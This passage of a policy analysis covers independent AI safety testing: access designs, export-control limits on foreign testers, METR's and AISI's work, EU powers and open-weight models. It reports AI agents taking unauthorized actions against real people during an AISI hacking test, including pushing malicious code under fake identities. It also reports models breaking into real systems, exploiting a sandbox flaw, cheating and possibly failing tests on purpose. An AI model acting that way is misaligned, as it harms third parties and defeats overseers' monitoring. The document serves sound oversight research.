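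The developer has to spare staff for weeks and may need document rooms, escorts and personnel screening like those Charnock and colleagues describe in other industries. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate the test.

Of the four designs, this one carries the most export-control risk for a foreign tester, even though no weights leave the developer's premises. The deemed-export rule was written to cover source code and unpublished technical documents, so letting a French citizen read them in San Francisco would be an export to France. An American could read everything but would need to be careful about what she described to colleagues in London afterward.

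In a **secured remote environment**, the tester logs in from outside to a locked-down machine on the developer's network. She can run her own tools on the model's internal activity but cannot download files, and the company logs what she does. This suits the question about deliberate failure well because, if she finds no sign in one part of the model that it recognized the test, she can look at another part a few minutes later.

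Building such an environment takes money and skilled staff. Some versions use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps each side's secrets from the other. Enclaves require everyone to be online at once. Charnock and colleagues also expect that such tools will need to become more efficient at large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

The ban on downloads protects the company against theft, but it does much less to satisfy export law, because a foreign person can receive technology just by inspecting it. The legal risk depends on what appears on her screen. A chart of one signal over time reveals little, while the raw numbers from a whole layer of the model may reveal its weights. The machine running the model should also stay in the United States, because the EAR's allowance for storing encrypted files abroad does not clearly cover a machine in London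 that decrypts the weights to run them.

The tester writes a program that looks for signs of deliberate failure, and the company runs it beside the model and sends back only a score for each exercise. She never sees the model's internal activity. This works when she can state her question exactly in advance, but it works badly for exploration. If the program fails, she has to correct it without seeing why it failed, and each attempt may take someone a day. Unless an enclave hides the code, the company's staff can also read her test and might train the next model to pass it.

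A foreign tester has the strongest case here that she needs no license. A single grid of weights with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers, and 5,000 scores would give her far too little information to work them out. Even a dishonest program that returned one weight in place of each score would need 20,000 such runs to copy the grid, and the company would have many chances to notice. The company should still inspect the program and limit what it can return.

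A mixed team can combine these designs. In the ten-person American nonprofit from the earlier examples, the five members who need no license could explore the model's internal activity in the remote environment. Their five colleagues could write programs, receive the scores and use the API. These colleagues would be doing real research but would depend on the others to tell them where to look.

### METR's work inside the companies

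METR has tried several of these arrangements in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company might escape its control. METR's *Updates* also records two three-week projects to test the software that monitors AI agents. A METR employee worked on the one at Anthropic, and another worked on the one at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Both projects found previously unknown weaknesses that a tester with only API access could not have looked for.

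Anthropic expanded METR's access on October 15. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture.

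Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show what reviewers can produce with different amounts of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards were strong. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

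An outsider with only the public report would have judged the monitoring too favorably, so access to the private version improved the result. But nobody outside can check the examples to see whether METR read them correctly.

METR had much more information for its other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The two reviews cover different subjects, so the sharper disagreement may have nothing to do with the deeper access. But they show that a tester with a close relationship to a company can still contradict it in public.

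Preparing records for an outside reviewer can also reveal problems before the reviewer reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

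In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that trusted insiders are enough. The science of measuring whether humans could lose control of AI is immature, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. She thinks the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on judgments that others can't inspect. The withheld examples in METR's October review closely fit her complaint. Anthropic answers that some of its evidence would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Both points can be right for different pages of the same report, so the rules for deleting a passage are very important.

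### Security failures on the testers' side

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious failure so far. AISI lost access to Mythos 5 under the June order but had it back by July 25 at the latest. That week it was comparing two simulated computer networks on which models practice hacking. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off and internet access deliberately allowed.

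In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that several cases came close to causing it.

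The figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Neither rate is reliable. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents found and reused what it had left behind. AISI had also set up some exercises wrongly, which made the model believe it could not succeed within the rules, but some agents went out of bounds even with the right instructions. AISI is unsure when the models understood that they were dealing with real people.

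Nothing suggests that anyone could have copied the models' weights. Structured access protected against theft, but it did not reduce this danger, because the model acted through the tester's machines. A developer that provides a powerful agent without safeguards therefore has to consider the security of the tester's network as well as its own.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within about an hour. But the behavior had begun three days earlier, and staff found it through general security monitoring rather than by watching the test. AISI has since committed to monitoring evaluations as they run, with the ability to block out-of-bounds actions. It is building finer controls on internet access into its practice networks, and staff must now justify connecting a test to the internet. It is also checking that exercises are solvable, searching past tests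 for similar behavior, and arranging for METR to review the incident.

These changes can make tests less realistic. A model with no internet connection can't download the tools that a real attacker would use, so its score may understate the danger. AISI wants to preserve some realism by restricting the connection instead of removing it. That seems the right compromise, though someone must decide in advance which sites a hacking test needs.

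Other testers have had security problems too. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed took place in tests built by one outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit, and that others probed its public systems in May. The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. It called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterward.

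METR already had fairly strict rules for confidential models. It gives each one an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's answers (METR, 2026). Staff log in to most services from approved devices, outside experts give ongoing feedback on security, and METR runs security tests and audits at least once a year. A professor with two doctoral students would find most of this hard to match. If developers demand the same from everyone, only a few well-funded organizations may get structured access. Letting small groups work inside an environment that the developer or a larger institution maintains would reduce that problem.

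### Checking nationality

None of the accounts of these failures cites a tester's nationality as the cause. Developers still have a reason to ask testers their nationality, because another order like the one in June could make them liable for giving access to someone it bars.

If another such order came, a working check of each tester's status would let a company keep working with the Americans and green-card holders instead of shutting everyone out. METR's system already limits each researcher to the models she is authorized to see, so it could enforce this division without stopping the whole test.

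But the division harms the test more than the number of excluded researchers suggests. If the team's only specialist in reading a model's internal activity is a Chinese citizen, the team can no longer use that method. The remaining members may publish a conclusion that their excluded colleagues cannot check. A company that wants to avoid a particular critic also gains a respectable reason to exclude that person. Over time, an evaluator that wants reliable access may hire fewer foreigners.

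A contract can limit how much personal information the check collects. For most purposes, a developer needs to know only whether a tester is a foreign person and, if so, which country counts as theirs under the deemed-export rule. It doesn't need a birthplace or a résumé unless it is applying for a license. The evaluator could examine the documents and certify the result, so the developer never holds the passports of people who criticize it. Developers may resist, because civil penalties under the export rules do not depend on fault and a false certificate would not protect them. An outside firm could do the check if neither side trusts the other.

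The parties can also agree to apply a check only to access that needs it. Someone who receives scores from a program does not need the same screening as someone who reads source code. For organizations, the contract should name the legal entity that does the work, since that entity may itself be a foreign person. Accenture's parent company, for instance, is Irish and would be one.

Finally, a contract can specify what happens if a government order restricts testing. The developer could promise to keep working with every tester the order does not cover, preserve the model version under test, and restore the lost days on that version once the restriction ends. These promises can't override an order, but they would stop a developer from using one as an excuse to end a test that was going badly.

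### Who decides what testers may publish

Publication terms have improved quickly, at least at Anthropic. For the October 20 review, the company could veto the whole text or delete any part of it. It used neither power, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company's comments changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring only about this one review, because the public can't read a review that a company has vetoed.

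The review that METR published on November 5 had different terms. Anthropic could delete non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers then know where the gaps are and how much to rely on the conclusion. For the six-person team now working inside Anthropic, 春夏冬 reports that the company cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

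In its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR (2025) read the text with and without the deletions and judged them justified on balance. For the next such report, in March 2026, METR (2026) assessed the deletions against four criteria. An evaluator who can compare the two versions can at least tell the public whether the deleted material is dangerous or just embarrassing to the company.

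Besides contracts, confidential knowledge itself makes people careful about everything they say. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. It also lists confirming that it lacks access to something as a mistake to avoid, since that reveals by elimination what it does have. This rule is sensible for an organization that works with several competitors, but it may also be why METR did not say, in its public account of the period around the June order, whether it lost access to the two models. When the next order comes, the people best placed to describe its effect on testing may feel less free than others to discuss it.

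Evaluators' independence also depends on money and future access. Donations fund METR, which reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its work still depends on companies for access and free model use. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works on the company's computers in the company's offices does depend on it operationally. The team may also soften its findings, without anyone asking it to, so that it can test the next model.

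Several terms would limit these pressures:

- The company may delete only confidential facts that it supplied and details that would help an attacker, and it must do so within a fixed period, such as 30 days.
- The evaluator may always state that the company deleted something, and whether a conclusion rests on it.
- A second evaluator, chosen without the company's approval, may read the deleted passages and say whether it agrees.
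- Access continues for a set number of model releases, whatever the reports say, and the company can end it early only for a security breach.
- The evaluator may tell the public when it has lost access and whether an export restriction was the reason.

The limit on deletions also protects foreign testers, because findings that a company may suppress can lose the fundamental research exclusion.

A second evaluator would do most to answer Cotra's objection, since it would provide at least one independent check on judgments that the public can't inspect. It would also be the hardest term to get, because the company would have to trust another organization with its most sensitive evidence, and a license requirement might bar that organization's foreign staff from reading it.

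## Testers abroad and agreements between governments

AISI has had unusually deep access to American models for a foreign body, but all of it was voluntary. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, early safeguards, classifier data and internal security information, and that their findings led it to change its defenses. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Five months later, Anthropic released a new Mythos model without letting AISI test it first.

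### The Mythos 5.1 refusal

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, 2026. The Financial Times reported that it was the first major model that a developer had withheld from AISI until after launch, and that comparable American organizations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson says in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release at about the same time.

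Anthropic did not explain the decision. British officials suspected that American companies were becoming protectionist to fall in line with the Trump administration, and later reports gave some support to that suspicion. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico broke the story on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior administration official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the government to give Mythos 5.1 to more partners, including foreign ones. According to CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is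 now deciding who gets access*, officials must now approve the partner lists for both companies' restricted programs.

Some of the evidence is harder to reconcile with a policy that covered every frontier model. AISI received GPT-6 Astra, and it tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had limited that model to selected American organizations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the White House request to models that the companies launched on September 22, three weeks after Mythos 5.1.

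A security pause could also have contributed to the refusal, though American pressure still seems the most likely reason. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions against real people during an AISI test in July, and Anthropic responded by pausing some outside cyber evaluations and tightening its containment. Anthropic also describes a partner seeing Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox during external tests, so some outside testing continued.

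The September request was not an export control, so AISI had no license to apply for, and no license exception would have helped. The British government could only try to persuade the US government to reconsider.

### How AISI regained access

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied for it privately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

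AISI's later work supports the Telegraph's account. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, draws on tests of models before their release. One of them was a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic released the finished model on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). AISI therefore probably received the pre-release version between October 11 and November 9. That would have given it at most 20 business days before the release, just meeting the guideline in the EU's code of practice.

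The terms are not public. AISI evidently got more access than an ordinary customer would, since it could test without safeguards, and it was free to publish unfavorable results. It also published results for a model it called only DERWENT, without naming the developer, which suggests that some early access comes with a promise of confidentiality. It is unclear whether the US government still tests each model first.

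The reversal helped AISI but not private testers abroad. Apollo Research, for example, has to arrange its own access from London. Anthropic invites organizations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos, but a nonprofit that tests models for scheming does not obviously fit either description.

### The case for keeping the best models at home

The administration says it is going first to secure American systems before sharing a new model with partners. A model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in American hospitals and power companies too. Each additional organization with the model is another place from which someone could steal access or leak an unfixed flaw. AISI's July incident shows that even a capable, well-meaning tester can lose control of a model.

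Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organization, expects more refusals because Washington increasingly treats the American lead in AI as a security asset. To Washington, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

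The British government responds that the risks cross borders and no country can deal with them alone. Chatham House argues that excluding allied institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis caused by AI, and weakens the evidence that everyone would need in one. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the United States loses some of the best available testing of its own models when it excludes AISI. In June AISI reported progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which American officials had good reason to want to know about.

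The security argument justifies a short head start. But it can easily become an exclusion, because testers' findings are most useful before release, while the developer can still change the safeguards. The June executive order allows up to 30 days for the government's early access. If AISI could start only after that and took 20 business days, the two tests would take about 58 days in total. A developer with competitors would be tempted to release the model after the first 30. Letting AISI start ten days into the American review would shorten the total to about 38 days and still give officials time to begin fixing their most important systems.

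### ENISA's wait and the EU's legal powers

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks and an interruption from the June order. By then Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. An older model is still useful for finding flaws in European systems, but testing it can't reveal what the newest one can do.

The European Commission has a legal claim to access, unlike ENISA, which had to negotiate for it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information from a developer. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk at the European level, or to judge whether the developer complies if those documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts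 to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

RUSI contrasts these published powers with the American early review, which depends on a classified threshold. A developer can read the AI Act and work out what the Commission may ask for. But the Act gives a right of access only to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so a professor in Warsaw cannot use Article 92 to get a model for her own research.

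The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, deals with outside evaluators more directly. It calls for them to have "appropriate access" but, as RUSI points out, does not define the term. The 20-business-day guideline covers how long a test should usually last, but not how deep it should go. A developer could offer an API with the safeguards on and call that appropriate, while an evaluator might argue that ruling out a dangerous capability requires fine-tuning. The access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose could supply a definition.

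RUSI also reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Its findings could lead to a fine. AISI cannot impose fines, which may be one reason companies have given it so much access. But Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concludes from the Mythos 5.1 refusal that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

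### When EU law demands what US law forbids

Suppose the Commerce Department again requires a license to give a model to any foreign person, and the AI Office decides to evaluate that model. The Office appoints a French professor in Paris and an American researcher in Boston. It asks the developer for API access without safeguards and for the source code that runs the model.

The developer might first argue that the AI Act does not apply. The Act covers models placed on the European market, so the AI Office may have no claim to one that only American partners have received. A developer that withdrew a model from every customer, as Anthropic did in June, could make a similar argument. But Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model. If Commerce restricted only the Mythos version, the AI Office could make the untested argument that the Act concerns the underlying model, which Anthropic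 already sells to Europeans as Fable.

If the Act does apply, the API request may not create a conflict. Using a model through an API is probably not an export of it, so the developer could give both experts access without a license. If Commerce had issued another order like the one in June, it would probably disagree. The developer could then ask the AI Office to let the American run the tests in Boston and send the scores to Brussels. The American would have to leave out any answers that contained controlled technology.

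The source code is harder, because sending it to Paris would plainly be an export. The American could read it in Boston without a license and report her conclusions, as long as she did not describe the code in enough detail to release it. The AI Office might accept this, since the Act lets it discuss internal tests and safeguards with a developer before demanding access. Or it might object that a regulator should be able to check its expert's work.

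In that case the developer would have to apply to BIS for a license, and the Commission could set a later deadline while BIS decided.

If BIS refused and the Commission still insisted, the developer would have to break one of the two laws. It would almost certainly obey BIS, because a willful export violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison, while the Commission can only impose a fine. The fine has to be proportionate, so a company that had applied for a license and offered an American expert would have a good case for a small one.

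The Commission can also restrict a model on the European market. That would hurt European customers without getting the model tested, and it would have little effect if the American order had already cut those customers off. EU law can therefore give a developer a strong reason to ask Commerce for permission, but it can't make Commerce grant it. Only an agreement with the United States or an exemption in American rules could do that.

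### Agreements between testing institutes

According to AISI, the British and American institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange experts. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. In July 2026, a month after the order against Anthropic, they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. That September, the White House asked developers to withhold their models from AISI, despite the agreement to share model access.

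The main weakness of such memoranda is that they only express what two governments intend, so a tester cannot go to court if one of them changes its mind. A memorandum also can't waive a license requirement. It could still be useful against informal requests like the one in September, which export law does not govern. The White House would find it more embarrassing to make such a request if it had promised in writing not to.

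The US government also has memoranda with the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the government had agreed on testing with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had updated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI has its own agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Such agreements can set out what a tester will receive, but the developer could still give in to pressure from Washington.

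Britain has also made agreements with other allies. AISI agreed in May to share research findings with Australia's institute, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security at the end of June. On October 13 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership from 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on models' capabilities, risks and testing methods. It also provides for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The governments promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

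Such agreements let small institutes learn from AISI's results without repeating every test. They can't replace access to models, because Canada has no power to give AISI an unreleased American model. The EAR also still apply to any controlled technology in results that AISI passes on to another country.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from several governments. It ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents in 2025 and met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice. The network can't require a developer or a government to do anything, but it would be a sensible place to agree on what "appropriate access" means, so that each institute does not have to negotiate this alone.

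### Exemptions by country

A license exception for allied countries would have more legal force, and the EAR already contain several. License Exception STA lets American companies send many sensitive items to governments, private companies and universities in about three dozen countries if the recipient first accepts certain conditions in writing. Part of another exception, GOV, covers official use by agencies of cooperating national governments. AISI is such an agency, but Apollo Research is not, and the EU's AI Office does not obviously count as part of a national government.

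BIS could write a similar exception for safety testing. It would be easy to administer, because a developer could check the tester's country against a list. But it would exclude testers in unlisted countries such as Brazil, and it might not cover a Chinese doctoral student at a British university. The model clause for a safety research exception, discussed earlier, would reach more people because it covers every country not under a US arms embargo.

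The State Department's arms rules go further for Britain and Australia. Since September 2024, section 126.7 has let approved organizations in those countries and the United States exchange most military items without individual licenses, in support of AUKUS, the security partnership the three formed in 2021. Approved organizations can include companies and universities, so a similar exemption for AI could admit private testers. However, the State Department excludes some technologies from the exemption, and the most capable models would be obvious candidates for exclusion from an AI version.

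Congress made this kind of exemption conditional on the partners having export controls comparable to American ones. Australia passed a law that makes it an offense to supply certain controlled technology to foreigners inside Australia without a permit, though it exempts citizens of 25 countries and fundamental research. If the United States required similar controls in return for access to AI models, a British professor could use an American model more easily but might need a permit to show it to her Chinese student.

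### Joint testing on American soil

AISI's staff could also travel to the United States to test models alongside CAISI. AISI announced a San Francisco office in 2024, which would make this easier. The weights would stay in the country and American officials could supervise the work, which would address much of the security concern.

Foreign testers who travel to the United States could still need licenses, because the deemed-export rule would apply to any source code or unpublished technical documents they saw. Traveling would help more if the Remote Access Security Act became law, since the bill might not cover a tester in the same building as the servers.

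American staff could run the parts that foreign visitors are not allowed to see, using tests that AISI designed. This would still use AISI's expertise, but AISI would depend on its hosts for the results.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Whom it can cover | How the US could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum between institutes | A political promise; can't waive a license requirement | Government testers | At any time |
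| International network | None | Member governments' institutes | By no longer taking part |
| License exception by country | Binding while BIS keeps it | Governments, companies and universities, depending on the wording | BIS can change the rule, usually without advance notice |
| Exemption like the one for Britain and Australia | A binding rule that Congress has backed by statute | Approved public and private organizations | Easily for one technology, by excluding it; harder for the whole exemption |
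| Joint testing in the US | Depends on the agreement; visitors may still need licenses | Anyone the hosts invite | By ending the invitation |

Britain has faced a license requirement and an informal request within four months, so it has reason to seek both a license exception that includes private testers and a memorandum. The exception would protect best against another license requirement, but the memorandum would protect better against another informal request. Britain's best opportunity may be to ask for a memorandum that sets how long the United States can test a model alone, since the October reversal suggests that the White House is willing to let AISI see models early.

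### The Manchester Compact

At the G7 summit in June, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models, but the talks were inconclusive. Britain now wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to reach a wider agreement. On November 30, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that it would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

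The commitment to independent checks is ambiguous. A developer might satisfy it by hiring an American auditing firm, even if no foreign tester ever saw the model. To help AISI or Apollo Research, the compact would have to allow checks across borders and commit governments not to block qualified testers because of their nationality. It would also need to specify how much access testers should get, or it would repeat the problem with "appropriate access" in the EU's code.

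G20 agreements are political commitments, and the group includes China, Russia and the United States. All three would more readily accept a general principle than promise to let foreign institutes examine their best models. President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, though his administration has since started to ask more of them.

Britain has less bargaining power than the EU because no British law entitles AISI to access a model. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. While the G20 negotiates, AISI will probably still depend on voluntary access and on the US government's tolerance of it.

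## Open-weight models as a substitute, and China's proposed controls

Researchers who can't get access to a closed American model can download an open-weight one and start work the same day. They don't need an invitation from a developer, and their nationality doesn't matter, because the EAR do not control published weights. On November 4, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it level with Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5, and foreigners could download it less than five months after the Commerce Department barred them from Fable 5.

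### What researchers can do with the weights

A researcher with her own copy of a model can record its internal activity, alter that activity and see how the model's answers change. If she suspects that the model fails hacking exercises on purpose, she can look for a signal that appears when an exercise resembles a test, suppress that signal and run the same exercises again. If the score rises sharply, she has good evidence that the model was failing on purpose.

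She can also retrain the model in several ways to see which ones destroy its safeguards, and publish the altered versions for others to examine. Her copy stays the same, so a group in São Paulo can repeat the experiment next year. Testers of Fable 5 could not count on being able to repeat an experiment, because Anthropic changed its classifiers within weeks of the release.

Outsiders can measure dangerous capabilities in open-weight models too. In an October study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding unknown flaws, because the fixes show where the flaws are. But Firefox's developers had not yet shipped the fixes, so an attacker could have used the exploits against ordinary users in the meantime.

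Such a problem is harder to fix in an open-weight model than in a closed one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The maker of GLM 5.3 can't add a classifier to copies already downloaded. Firefox's developers can respond by shipping fixes faster.

Open weights also leave out much of the information that safety researchers want. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe. A researcher who finds that a model can explain how to modify a pathogen usually can't trace that ability to particular documents, or check whether removing them from the training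 data would have helped. Groups such as Ai2 and EleutherAI release fully open models, but these are not among the leading models.

The other obstacle is hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Storing them at one byte each takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, or 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Running the model takes additional memory, and retraining all of it takes several times as much as storing it. A professor with a small grant may be legally allowed to study such a model but unable to afford the hardware.

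### What downloadable models can't replace

Downloading an open-weight model doesn't give researchers access to the safeguards deployed with a closed one. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, run on Anthropic's servers, so a jailbreak that works on a downloaded Kimi model shows little about whether Anthropic would block it on Fable 5.

A tester also cannot assume that two models with the same score behave alike. METR's finding about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and AISI's finding about unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 both came from testing those particular models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead in one area by training directly on their users' feedback. If that training also produced undesirable behavior, researchers working only on open models might never see it.

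Open weights don't help researchers answer questions like those METR studied at Anthropic and OpenAI, such as how well a company monitors its own agents.

A team can use an open model to prepare for a short test of a closed one. If it has a week of access in March, it can spend January and February writing exercises, finding the badly designed ones and building a program that looks for signs that a model is failing exercises on purpose. The team will have to retrain the program on the closed model, because no two models have the same internal activity, but it won't spend its week finding out which exercises don't work. This preparation helps a good deal, but much less if the team never gets access.

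### How far behind open models are

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index he uses with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

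Other measurements put open models further behind. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla gets about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of the tasks that models can finish. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the tests with secret questions probably measure the gap more accurately.

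Raschka's figure may understate the gap for safety testing for two more reasons. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Mozilla points out that a similar index scores Fable 5 together with its fallbacks to a weaker model, so the version without safeguards may be stronger than its score suggests. RUSI judged in June that open models had come close to the frontier on some hacking benchmarks, but that closed models were still better at the deepest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw.

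A lag of a few months hardly affects research into why safeguards fail in general, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to warn the public before a release. Fable 5.1 had already been available for 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases has ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026. Nine are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. A researcher who refused to use Chinese models would currently have to switch from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo, which is about three months further behind the frontier.

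This supply depends on companies that could stop releasing their weights. Some Chinese developers now keep their best weights closed, and Mozilla's September ranking of leading models has a separate label for weights that a developer has promised but not released. American politics could also disrupt the supply. For example, the draft defense amendment from June would limit work with listed Chinese companies.

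RUSI expects restrictions on closed American models to push more countries toward open weights, and notes that Singapore's national AI program builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Research on open-weight models is valuable in its own right because many people will use them whether or not American models are available.

### Announcement No. 48

On October 16, China's Commerce Ministry and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to the catalog of technologies that China bans or restricts for export (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). Twenty-three of them concern AI. The public could comment until November 15.

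The draft restricts the export of large models above certain thresholds, including 10²⁶ training operations or 2 trillion parameters. BIS used the same number of operations in ECCN 4E091, its withdrawn entry for model weights. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) indicates that how a model ranks against its rivals also matters.

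Other tests apply regardless of a model's size. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, explained them in an article carried by 凤凰网科技. The draft bans exports of models trained on "core data" and restricts exports of those trained on "important data", two categories from Chinese data security law. It also restricts exports of agents above a certain performance level, and bans them if the agents are mainly for uses such as defense, critical infrastructure or core government work.

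Two of the proposed entries could affect safety testers directly. 谢 and 黄 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that the draft bans exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restricts exports of AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws. A Chinese laboratory that builds a hacking test for AI models may need both technologies. In its public explanation, the Ministry of Commerce did not mention an exemption for reporting flaws like the one Wassenaar members adopted in 2017.

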